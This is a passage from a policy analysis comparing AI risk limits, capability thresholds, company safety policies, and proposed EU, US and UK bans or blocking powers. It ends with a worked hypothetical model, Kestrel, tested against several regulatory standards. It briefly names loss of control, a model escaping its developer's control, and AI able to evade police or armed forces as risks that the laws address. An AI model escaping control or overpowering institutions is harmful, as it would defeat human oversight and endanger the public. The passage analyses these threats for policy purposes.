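Researchers are trying to replace such opinions with models. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as setting out the steps by which a hazard could lead to harm, and then estimating how likely each step is and how much damage would follow. Setting out the steps first makes the estimate less likely to miss important dangers, and the estimate is needed to weigh those dangers against the cost of preventing them.

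*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a criminal group that attacks small companies with ransomware. AI could collect employees' email addresses, write the malicious software and compose convincing messages. A modeller would estimate how much time and skill AI saves at each step, how many more attacks would follow and succeed, and what the victims would lose. One team has built nine such models for cyberattacks. The team starts from the risk without AI and uses AI systems' test results to estimate how much AI changes each step.

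These models work best where past attacks provide data. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps how six kinds of catastrophe could unfold, including biological attacks and both sudden and gradual loss of control over AI. The maps can show where a safeguard might prevent a catastrophe, but they are qualitative and do not estimate how likely each catastrophe is. Modelling has made the least progress on loss of control, the risk with the largest possible loss, because it has no historical record and is therefore especially hard to quantify. Many people's estimates of the probability of extinction are nevertheless based on this risk.

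AI systems also lack the separate, understood parts that make a reactor analysis possible. Developers train a system on data instead of designing each component, so they often can't explain why it behaves as it does. Touzet and colleagues reviewed five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all five combine probability estimates with fixed safety requirements for the worst events. The researchers want work on AI systems whose safety can be proved, because developers can't give comparable guarantees for current systems.

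### Using a limit to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues propose a way to use risk limits before risk estimates become reliable. A company or regulator first sets a limit on the risk of a particular harm. It then models how an AI system's abilities could cause that harm, and works out which level of ability would push the risk above the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold. In everyday decisions, the company tests for the ability instead of estimating the risk again each time.

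Suppose terrorists have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of carrying out a major biological attack, and a regulator allows AI to add no more than another 1 in 1,000. An attack has five stages: developing the idea, acquiring the material, producing more of it, preparing it for use and releasing it. If AI raised the chance of success at every stage by 50%, an attack would become about 7.6 times as likely, far above the limit. The limit allows the total risk to double at most, so AI could raise the chance of success at each stage by no more than about 15%. The company could set its capability threshold there and run trials to see whether the system improves people's chances by more than that.

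The proposal would also correct a weakness in how companies set these thresholds. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies mostly ask whether an ability could cause great harm and pay less attention to how likely that harm is. A threshold set this way may be too strict if few criminals could obtain the system or if society has good defences. Companies may also accept much more risk from one ability than from another without noticing. If they estimated both risks in expected deaths, they could compare them.

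Koessler and colleagues think that, for now, a risk limit should only inform these decisions. A company could keep a capability threshold that appears too lax if it had good reason to distrust the risk estimate, or if the capability brought large benefits. If it exceeded the limit, it might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. This flexibility makes sense while risk estimates are poor, but it lets a company decide afterwards that a breach does not matter, which is also a drawback of the NRC's safety goals.

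### What a limit would have to cover

Whoever sets a limit also has to decide which harms count towards it. If regulators applied a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year separately to each of the 24 categories in the Delphi study, the total permitted risk could be as high as about 1 in 420 a year. To keep the total lower, they would need either a stricter limit for each category or a single limit for all of them. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies' safety policies usually consider each risk separately and rarely explain how to judge the total.

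The period over which risk is measured also matters. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit companies' planning, but someone who used an AI system to develop a biological weapon might need several years, so a one-year limit would miss that attack.

Many developers estimate "marginal risk", the amount that a new system adds to a baseline of existing risk. If the baseline includes competitors' systems, each release can look harmless while the total risk keeps rising. Ten releases that each raised the risk by 10% would multiply it by 2.6. Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies use different baselines, which makes their claims hard to compare. A fixed baseline, such as the risk before AI systems could help with an attack, would show the total increase.

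### Why developers test abilities instead

Developers can measure an AI system's abilities more easily than its effect on the world. Before release, when a company can still add safeguards, it can give the system a set of hacking tasks and count how many the system completes. To estimate the resulting risk, the company would also need to know how many attackers want to use the system, what they could do without it, and how well their targets can defend themselves. Governments keep some of this information secret.

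But Touzet and colleagues stress that an ability is only one input to a risk estimate. The same hacking skill is more dangerous if anyone can use the system than if only hospital security teams can. Tests can also miss an ability because the testers did not know how to bring it out, and users may later make the system more capable by connecting it to other software. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies often fail to set their thresholds low enough to allow for such errors.

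They also found that companies attach different consequences to their thresholds. If a system crossed one, Meta might not release it or might stop developing it, while Anthropic and OpenAI would mainly strengthen their safeguards. In aviation, by contrast, the regulator decides how often a catastrophic failure may occur, and every manufacturer has to meet the same standard. Behrens and Özcan found a similar arrangement in nuclear power, food and medicines, where governments define acceptable risk and companies have to show that their products meet the definition.

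### Astra and Anthropic's pledge to pause

OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has two main levels, High and Critical. Under the original 2023 version, OpenAI would stop developing a system that was still at the Critical level after the company had added safeguards. The 2025 revision required safeguards during development for any system with Critical capabilities.

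In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased system GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September, the company said in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first system at that level. Two days later, it began releasing the system. Only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

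The threshold temporarily halted some work and changed what OpenAI released, but it did not keep Astra off the market. That is consistent with the policy, because safeguards can reduce the risk from a dangerous ability. But the public then depends on the safeguards working, and OpenAI itself defined the threshold and decided whether the safeguards were good enough. The designation described what Astra could do and included no probability of harm, so it is not an example of a stated probability triggering a halt.

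Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a system's abilities, but it dropped that pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A serious argument for the change is that if one careful company stops and its rivals continue, the world may get equally dangerous systems from less careful developers. But under such a policy, the same system could be too dangerous to develop when Anthropic is far ahead and acceptable when a rival catches up, even though the danger to the public has not fallen. Every company could use this reasoning to justify continuing. Saeri and colleagues point out that a company that slows down bears the burden itself,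 while everyone shares the benefit. They conclude that voluntary action by developers is not enough. A limit that bound all developers would remove much of the excuse for continuing.

### Should regulators set a limit anyway?

Companies already accept some risk whenever they release a powerful system, even if they never quantify it. Koessler and colleagues argue that governments have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear. A published limit would leave developers free to find cheaper or better safeguards, whereas a rule requiring particular safeguards could soon be out of date.

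A limit could also improve the estimates. If companies had to show how they estimated the risk, they would have a reason to build risk models and collect data on near misses. Touzet and colleagues outline a system in which developers model the risk, independent experts check the work, and regulators compare the result with a limit set in advance. Estimates of reactor risk were also weak when the NRC adopted its safety goals.

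Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the opposing case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a forecaster needs either a record of similar events or a well-tested theory. Astronomers have both for asteroids, since they can count craters and calculate orbits, but nobody has either for human extinction caused by AI. They want governments to choose policies that make sense under a wide range of views about the risk, without relying on any particular probability.

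Breaking the risk into steps helps only if people can estimate the steps. In the biological attack example, if the estimated effect of AI were double the true effect at each of the five stages, the result would be 32 times too high. A company that wanted to meet the limit could choose slightly optimistic figures at every stage without any of them looking unreasonable. Regulators could ask different outside experts to estimate each stage, as Koessler and colleagues suggest, but those experts might share mistaken assumptions. A limit on deaths would also ignore harms that are hard to count, such as the loss of political freedom.

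These objections are strongest against a limit on extinction risk. As with core melts, confirming from experience alone that the yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without the event. The outcome would therefore depend almost entirely on who had the burden of proof, not on the number chosen. If developers had to prove that a system met the limit, none could, and the limit would amount to a ban. If regulators had to prove that a system exceeded it, they could never stop one.

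A limit on losses from AI-assisted cyberattacks is more practical. Insurers and police have records of past attacks, companies can test how much a system helps an attacker, and a few years of experience would show whether the loss estimates were badly wrong.

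## Which tests the laws and proposed bans on AI use

Legislators have so far avoided numerical risk limits for AI. The European Union bans certain uses of AI, and bills in the United States and Britain would ban superintelligence or let officials halt a dangerous model. No such US federal bill had become law by late November 2026, according to *United States*, an overview by the lawyer Tam. Several US states have passed laws, but these mainly require developers to publish safety plans, report incidents or undergo audits.

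### The European Union's AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned several uses of AI since February 2025. For example, employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions except for medical or safety reasons. The article also bans building face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet.

Most of these bans work like a hazard test, because a regulator only has to show that a company engages in the listed practice. Legislators did consider some benefits when they wrote the exceptions, such as the one that lets police use live facial recognition to look for a kidnapped child. The ban on manipulative AI, however, applies only if the technique causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Regulators therefore have to judge how probable the harm is, but the act doesn't set a numerical threshold. None of the bans has an end date. The Commission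 reviews the list every year, but only the EU's legislators can change it.

The Commission has also had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026. Under Article 93, it may tell a provider to add safeguards if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Where "necessary and appropriate", it may also tell the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This is a precautionary test, and the Commission has the burden of proof. A "substantiated" concern needs evidence, as in the *Pfizer* ruling. If the provider offers adequate safeguards, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

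### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

In October 2025 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, joined a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a guide to a US bill against new AI data centres, quotes these conditions.

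The condition about scientists is a strong precautionary test, because development stays illegal until its supporters have convinced most experts. The condition about the public lets voters refuse superintelligence even if the experts are satisfied. India's moratorium on Bt aubergine had similar conditions and lasted more than a decade. A legislature could make it easier to tell whether the conditions are met by naming a scientific panel, setting the majority the panel needs for approval and holding a referendum.

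A harder problem is that scientists may need to build more capable systems to learn how to control them. Unless experiments on weaker systems are enough, the ban would block the research that could justify lifting it, as the Philippine court's halt on field trials did.

American voters have already used public refusal to restrict data centres. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* reports that communities voted on roughly 45 data-centre measures in November 2026 and passed about 33 that restricted the centres. Voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local services, so the results are weak evidence of how they view superintelligence.

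### The US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence. They introduced it later that month as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, after its definition of superintelligence had changed. Their original summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. When they introduced the bill, they described superintelligence as AI that "exceeds" human abilities "across most domains", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity.

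The newer wording excludes a system that only matches human performance. But neither description specifies whether the comparison is with an average person or with the best specialist in each field. A system could beat the average person at law, medicine and programming long before it beat the best lawyers, doctors and programmers.

Sen. Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligent AI uses a hazard test based on what a system can do. Individuals who violate it could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could be forced to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty" (MeriTalk, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*).

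The most disputed part of the bill concerns "precursor" traits, meaning any that "could lead to" superintelligence. Del Schlangen (2026) reports in the libertarian magazine Reason that the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six listed traits. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Schlangen objects that the bill does not define recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI builds better AI, and that its criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. He also argues that the bill would outlaw systems already in use, because its sponsors have said today's models can automate research.

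The sponsors intend the bill to cover some existing systems. Casar said it would "immediately halt" dangerous abilities, including the ability to develop new AI in place of humans. The new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the removal of some dangerous abilities, so a developer might be able to keep a modified system. The sponsors' intent answers the complaint that the bill covers existing systems by accident, but not the complaint that its terms are vague. For example, a programming assistant that makes researchers 20% faster accelerates AI research, and its developer would need to know whether it does so "greatly" before risking a prison sentence.

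The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. Both versions were still in committee in November 2026 and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. President Trump opposes sweeping limits on AI, and overriding a veto would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate.

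### Compute thresholds

Landes reports that the same bill would pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process is running. Developers often estimate training compute by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the values a model learns) and the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would use about 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just over the limit. With 16 trillion tokens, it would use 9.6 × 10^24 operations and the pause would not apply, although the two models would be almost equally capable.

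The limit would also become less accurate over time. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, a system that needs 4 × 10^25 operations today would need 10^25 in two years and 5 × 10^24 in three, when it would fall outside the pause despite being just as dangerous.

Legislators attach different consequences to compute thresholds. The EU also uses 10^25, but only to impose extra duties. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), another US bill, sets its threshold at 10^26 and lets the energy secretary propose a new definition. Developers above that level would have to take part in a federal testing programme before deployment or pay at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

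A compute threshold is easy to check, which suits a temporary measure better than a permanent one. But the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill ends only when a new department writes its rules, which could take years if Congress does not fund the department or a president does not staff it. The EU's halt on GM crop approvals was also meant to last until new rules were ready, and it continued for more than five years.

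### The British bill

The British bill defines superintelligence by the danger it poses. ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, drafted the bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, covers any AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can overcome or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition would allow a system that outperformed every scientist but could not threaten these institutions, though it might ban a narrow hacking system that could paralyse the police.

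Anyone who intentionally developed such a system could go to prison for life. A court could fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and would normally order the model destroyed. Hoping to produce benefits or following a voluntary safety code would be no defence.

Reckless development would also be a crime. Prosecutors would have to show that there was a "substantial risk" the work could lead to superintelligence, and that a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have acted differently. The draft presumes a substantial risk if the work materially improves a system's ability to independently hack computers, manipulate people into harmful acts, acquire money, or develop dangerous technology such as biological weapons. It gives no figure for how large a risk must be to count as substantial.

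That presumption moves part of the burden of proof onto the developer and could apply to ordinary products. Training a model to find mistakes in software, for example, may also make it better at hacking. The draft deals with this partly through regulations. The home secretary would have to list the precautions developers must take, explain how each reduces the risk, and give evidence that together they restrict no more than necessary. The home secretary would have to review this reasoning at least every six months.

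The draft also gives the home secretary a separate emergency power with a precautionary test. The home secretary could order a developer to stop an activity if one of the listed abilities posed, or was close to posing, "a material risk to the security of the United Kingdom", even if the developer had broken no rule. The order would last at most six months, and the home secretary could renew it only after reviewing the evidence and giving Parliament reasons. Officials would also have to consider the effect on lawful work and whether a milder measure would be enough. These limits are close to the European Commission's conditions for precaution. The ban on superintelligence has no such review and would last until Parliament repealed it.

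The bill was scheduled for its second reading, the first debate on its principles, on 13 November 2026. It was unlikely to pass because private members' bills rarely become law and the government had already rejected the idea. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported in September that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. At the end of November, Burnham called for international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He proposed four guardrails, none of which was a ban.

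A House of Commons committee has proposed something between the two. It called for a regulator that could pause risky training, prohibit deployment and suspend services, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee criticised Britain's lack of defined risk thresholds and wanted ministers, who answer to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. Of these British proposals, this comes closest to a risk limit, though the committee did not suggest a number.

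### Powers to block a dangerous model

Three bills in the US Congress would let the government block individual models without banning superintelligence as a class. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The burden of proof would therefore fall mainly on the developer.
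- **The revised FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would use independent organisations to evaluate models and let the government block dangerous ones, but it has no binding federal safety standards.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

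The SAFE AI Act also includes an emergency power to stop models that pose what one of its sponsors calls "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). This power would take effect almost at once, but most of the act would take effect after 18 months. If AI systems' abilities doubled every six months, they would be eight times greater by then. The act would also let officials limit how quickly a company's models improve, which Hashim and colleagues think could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

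Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with a more exact standard. The government could block only models that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

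This standard sets a threshold for the harm but not for its probability, so how likely the harm must be depends mostly on how "imminent" is interpreted. A model with a 90% chance of killing 60 people next week would qualify, while one with a 1% chance of killing a million people over the next five years might not, although its expected death toll is 10,000 instead of 54. A narrow standard protects companies from officials who block models for political reasons. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

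Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a broader outline on 30 November. Under it, officials could block a model's training, internal use or release if it posed an unacceptable risk to society, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). They could also block a model that passed a capability threshold without matching safeguards, as La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports. The capability rule resembles a hazard test, except that a developer can release the model once its safeguards are good enough. The unacceptable-risk rule leaves officials to decide what risk is acceptable.

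Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. The responsible agency could extend the wait. This short moratorium would apply whatever the estimated risk and give researchers time to study each new model. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version on itself.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rightly rejects the idea that AI carries "some fixed, random probability of disaster", because developers and governments can change the risk. A risk limit can still apply to a risk that people can change. An AI developer could add safeguards until a model met the limit, as the Dutch filling stations did, if anyone could measure the safeguards' effect.

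A plan by Representative Pramila Jayapal would place an even heavier burden on developers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate, and developers would have to show that high-risk systems were safe before releasing them. The plan does not yet define an AI company.

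### Development abroad and lost benefits

Amodei calls a pause or a permanent stop "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that developers can make it safe. Sanders answers the concern about rival states by comparing AI to nuclear weapons. He told the Associated Press that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a treaty with the Soviet Union and that the United States could do the same with China (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). His bill would also use export controls to slow development elsewhere.

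A ban in one country could still reduce the risk without a treaty, depending on how much work moves abroad and how careful the developers there are. Suppose a country's developers cause 60% of the world's AI risk, and a ban stops half their work and sends the other half abroad. If the foreign developers are equally careful, the total risk falls by 30%. If they cause twice as much risk for the same work, the total doesn't fall. ControlAI's draft would permit this move, because it exempts activities carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom. It would also require the government to seek a worldwide ban, but other countries could refuse.

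The objection about benefits is strongest against a permanent ban. The Commons committee calculated that AI could make Britain's economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Supporters of a ban can reply that much of this growth would come from systems that fall short of superintelligence and would remain legal. That reply works better for the British bill than for the American one, because the American bill's list of precursor traits covers some current systems. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI researcher who supports the American bill, accepts that superintelligence could go "extremely right" as well as "extremely wrong" but thinks nobody should take the gamble. This is close to maximin reasoning, and it would not persuade someone who expects superintelligence to cure fatal diseases.

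Casar thinks the slowdown Amodei calls for is inadequate. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," he wrote in response, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. They disagree mainly about whether developers can learn to control such systems, and none of the bills would settle that question.

### How the measures compare

None of the published texts or summaries of these measures gives a probability that would trigger a ban. The table shows how the measures differ in other respects.

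| Measure | Closest test | Trigger | Who must prove what | Do benefits count? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU banned uses | Hazard | A listed practice | Regulator must show the practice | Only through exceptions | Legislators change the list |
| EU power over models | Precautionary | Serious, substantiated concern, or another need for action | Commission must justify the measure | Partly, through proportionality | Adequate safeguards |
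| 2025 statement | Precautionary and public refusal | Any development of superintelligence | Supporters must convince scientists and the public | Only if they sway the public | Scientific consensus and public support |
| US ban | Hazard | Superintelligence or a precursor trait | Prosecutors must show the ability | No | Repeal |
| US pause | Precautionary | More than 10^25 operations | Regulator must show the compute used | No | New rules and reviews |
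| British ban | Hazard | Ability to overcome state authorities | Prosecutors, helped by a presumption of risk | No | Repeal |
| British emergency order | Precautionary | Material risk to national security | Home secretary must give evidence | Partly | Six months, unless renewed |
| MONITOR Act | Precautionary | Release without approval | Developer must satisfy the regulator | Unclear | Approval |
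| SAFE AI Act emergency power | Precautionary | Serious and immediate danger | Government must identify the danger | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Precautionary, with a minimum harm | Imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Government must show the risk | Unclear | Unclear |
| Amodei's outline | Precautionary and hazard | Unacceptable risk, or an ability without matching safeguards | Officials must judge the risk or the safeguards | Unclear | Adequate safeguards |

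### One model under five tests

Suppose a company in a country of 100 million people finishes a model called Kestrel. Trials show that it helps untrained people make a dangerous virus. Everyone accepts that releasing it would create a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. The release would also bring $40 billion a year in benefits. The company could cut the yearly chance of an attack to 1 in a million by checking every user, at a cost of $12 billion a year, but Kestrel would keep its dangerous ability.

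**Hazard test.** If the law names this ability, Kestrel is illegal. The checks make no difference, because they do not remove the ability.

**Risk limit.** An attack would kill 1 in 100 people, so each person's risk is 1 in 100,000 a year. That is below the British limit of 1 in 10,000, but high enough for regulators to require any reasonably practicable safeguard. The checks would prevent an average of 999 deaths a year, worth about $10 billion at $10 million each. They cost 1.2 times as much, which is probably not grossly disproportionate, so the company would have to introduce them. A limit on large accidents is stricter. If the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 or more people must not exceed 1 in 10,000, Kestrel's risk is ten times the limit without the checks and well below it with them.

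**Cost-benefit test.** Without the checks, Kestrel causes an expected loss of $10 billion a year and leaves a net benefit of $30 billion. With them, the net benefit is about $28 billion. A regulator using this test would therefore allow release without the checks. A ban would be better than release without checks if the true probability of an attack were above 1 in 250 a year, for example 1 in 100.

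A strong **precautionary test** would require the company to prove that Kestrel is safe, which it could not do even with the checks. The European Commission's version would probably allow the release with checks, since the checks give almost as much protection as a ban. In Kaivanto's model, wrongly banning Kestrel has about four times the expected loss of wrongly permitting it. If further studies were moderately informative, that difference would be too small to justify acting at once, so the regulator would wait for more results.

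**Public refusal.** Voters could reject Kestrel with or without the checks. Each person's risk would be less than a tenth of the risk of dying on American roads, but voters may reasonably object to a risk of a million people dying at once.

| Test | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard test | Ban | Ban |
| Limit on individual risk, with the British duty | Not allowed until the company adds checks | Permit |
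| Limit on large accidents | Ban | Permit |
| Cost-benefit test | Permit | Permit, but the checks cost more than they save |
| Precautionary test, strong version | Ban | Ban |
| Precautionary test, Commission's version | Restrict or delay | Probably permit |
| Public refusal | Voters decide | Voters decide |

The bills would also treat Kestrel differently. Sanders and Casar want to halt any AI that can develop biological weapons, so their bill would probably ban Kestrel. Under Anthropic's draft, the government might have to allow it, because a 1 in 1,000 chance over a year may not count as imminent. ControlAI's draft would count the ability as a precursor skill only if Kestrel's users did little more than carry out its instructions.

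If an attack would instead kill all 100 million people, the expected loss without checks would be $1 trillion a year, and each person's risk would be ten times the British limit. The cost-benefit test and both risk limits would then forbid release without checks. With the checks, the expected loss would fall to $1 billion a year and all three tests would still allow release, unless the regulator also counted future generations. That result depends on the checks reducing the risk a thousandfold. If the checks reduced it only tenfold, the expected loss would be $100 billion a year, and the cost-benefit test would support a ban.
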